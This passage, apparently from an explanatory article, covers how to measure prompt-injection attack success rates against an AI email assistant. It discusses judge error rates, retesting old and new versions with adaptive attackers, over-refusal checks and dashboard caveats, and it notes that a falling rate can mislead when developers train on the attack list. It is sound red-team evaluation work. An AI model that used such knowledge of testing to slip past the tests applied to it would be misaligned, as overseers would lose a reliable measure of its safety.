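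Teams shouldn't borrow these error rates from another model to save on labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applied one set of error rates to two models' answers to exam questions. In one subject, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The danger is greatest when sensitivity is only slightly above the false-positive rate, because the correction divides by the difference and so magnifies any error. On biology questions, one judge's difference was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other.

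When rates are this low, reading the replies is often simpler than correcting for the judge's errors. In the second quarter, a person could check all 30 reported successes in an afternoon. The 470 reported failures matter more because they include the 30 successful attacks the judge missed. A random sample of 100 reported failures would contain about six of those attacks, and almost certainly at least one.

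### Records that can show progress

A team could keep the following records for the email assistant.

| Record | How to keep it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Static set | Rerun every past successful attack on each new version | A rise means an old flaw has returned |
| Adaptive attacker | Fix the goals, tries, hours, access and computing; add new techniques regularly | How the current version holds up against today's attacks |
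| Old versions | Run the new attacker on the previous version as well | Whether the new version is harder to break |
| Judge audit | Have people check reported successes and a sample of failures, separately for each version | Whether the judge caused the change |
| Over-refusal | Send legitimate requests, including some that resemble attacks | Whether the assistant is merely refusing more |
| Severity | Record the damage from each success and the worst case | Whether rarer successes have become more harmful |
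| Repair time | Count the days from a report until a fix withstands new attacks | Whether the company is getting faster at repairs |

Retesting the old versions is the easiest step to skip. Suppose the team builds a stronger attacker between spring and autumn, then tests the spring and autumn versions of the system with both the old attacker and the new one.

| | Spring attacker | Autumn attacker |
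|---|---|---|
| Spring version | 12% | 40% |
| Autumn version | 3% | 25% |

If a report gave only each season's current result, the ASR would appear to roughly double, from 12% to 25%, even though the autumn version did better against both attackers. The spring attacker's fall from 12% to 3% probably overstates the gain, because the developers had seen the spring attacks. The autumn attacker's fall from 40% to 25% is better evidence. Anthropic's results with the older and newer Shade had this layout, and Google runs its attacks on past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini.

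The autumn attacker should get the same chance to adapt to each version. If the team develops its attacks only on the old version, the new one will look stronger than it is. The test also needs enough goals. With 50 goals, the 15-point gap between 40% and 25% has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 33 points, and with 200 it narrows to between 6 and 24. Keeping the old version also guards against the problem in *RAISED*. If the attacker can't break a version that the team knows to be weak, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new one is resilient.

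When testers renew a set of attacks, they need different ideas as well as more prompts, since the larger set in the PIPETTE study didn't produce a better-defended model. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a bank of attacks whose difficulty testers have measured on many models, as exam boards do with questions. Testers could then replace old attacks while keeping scores comparable, and choose attacks hard enough to separate two strong systems. But an attack gets easier to resist once developers train on it, so testers would need to remeasure the bank regularly and maintain some secrecy.

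These checks take more work than reporting a single number, because testing two versions roughly doubles the computing and people have to read replies. Some old versions won't be available because model suppliers retire them, but the team can at least run the outgoing and incoming models side by side before the switch.

### The case for a simple dashboard

Many teams don't have the resources to keep these records, and a weekly chart of the ASR is much better than nothing. It is cheap, runs without supervision, and is easy for managers to understand. It can also reveal a bad update within hours, whereas a careful adaptive test may take weeks.

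The correction formula itself offers some support for such charts. If the judge's error rates stay constant, then

change in observed rate = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × change in true rate

With the first quarter's judge, a true fall of 7.9 points shows up as a fall of 6, so the chart understates the change but gets its direction right. The same reasoning applies to many other faults. For example, a list with a few silly requests can still show a change, as long as nobody edits the list and the system doesn't start refusing those requests for unrelated reasons.

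Many real attackers will use old attacks. Nasr and colleagues criticize static tests, but accept that filters still have practical value against unsophisticated attackers even when adaptive attackers can beat them. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their demands to red teaming that only looks for flaws, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

A falling attack success rate (ASR) can mislead when developers are under pressure to lower it, because they can train on the list of attacks. The judge's errors may also change with every new model, as Fiedler's results suggest. A dashboard should show the attempt budget, the judge's version and the date of the newest attack beside each figure. When any of these changes, the team should run the old and new set-ups together once and start a new line on the chart. Promptfoo advises treating an ASR with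 missing details as "directional, not comparable", which is reasonable for an internal chart too.

A sudden rise in attack success rate on such a chart is enough reason to hold a release until someone has read the replies. A lower rate justifies approving a release only if an adaptive attacker has also had a fair chance to break both versions.
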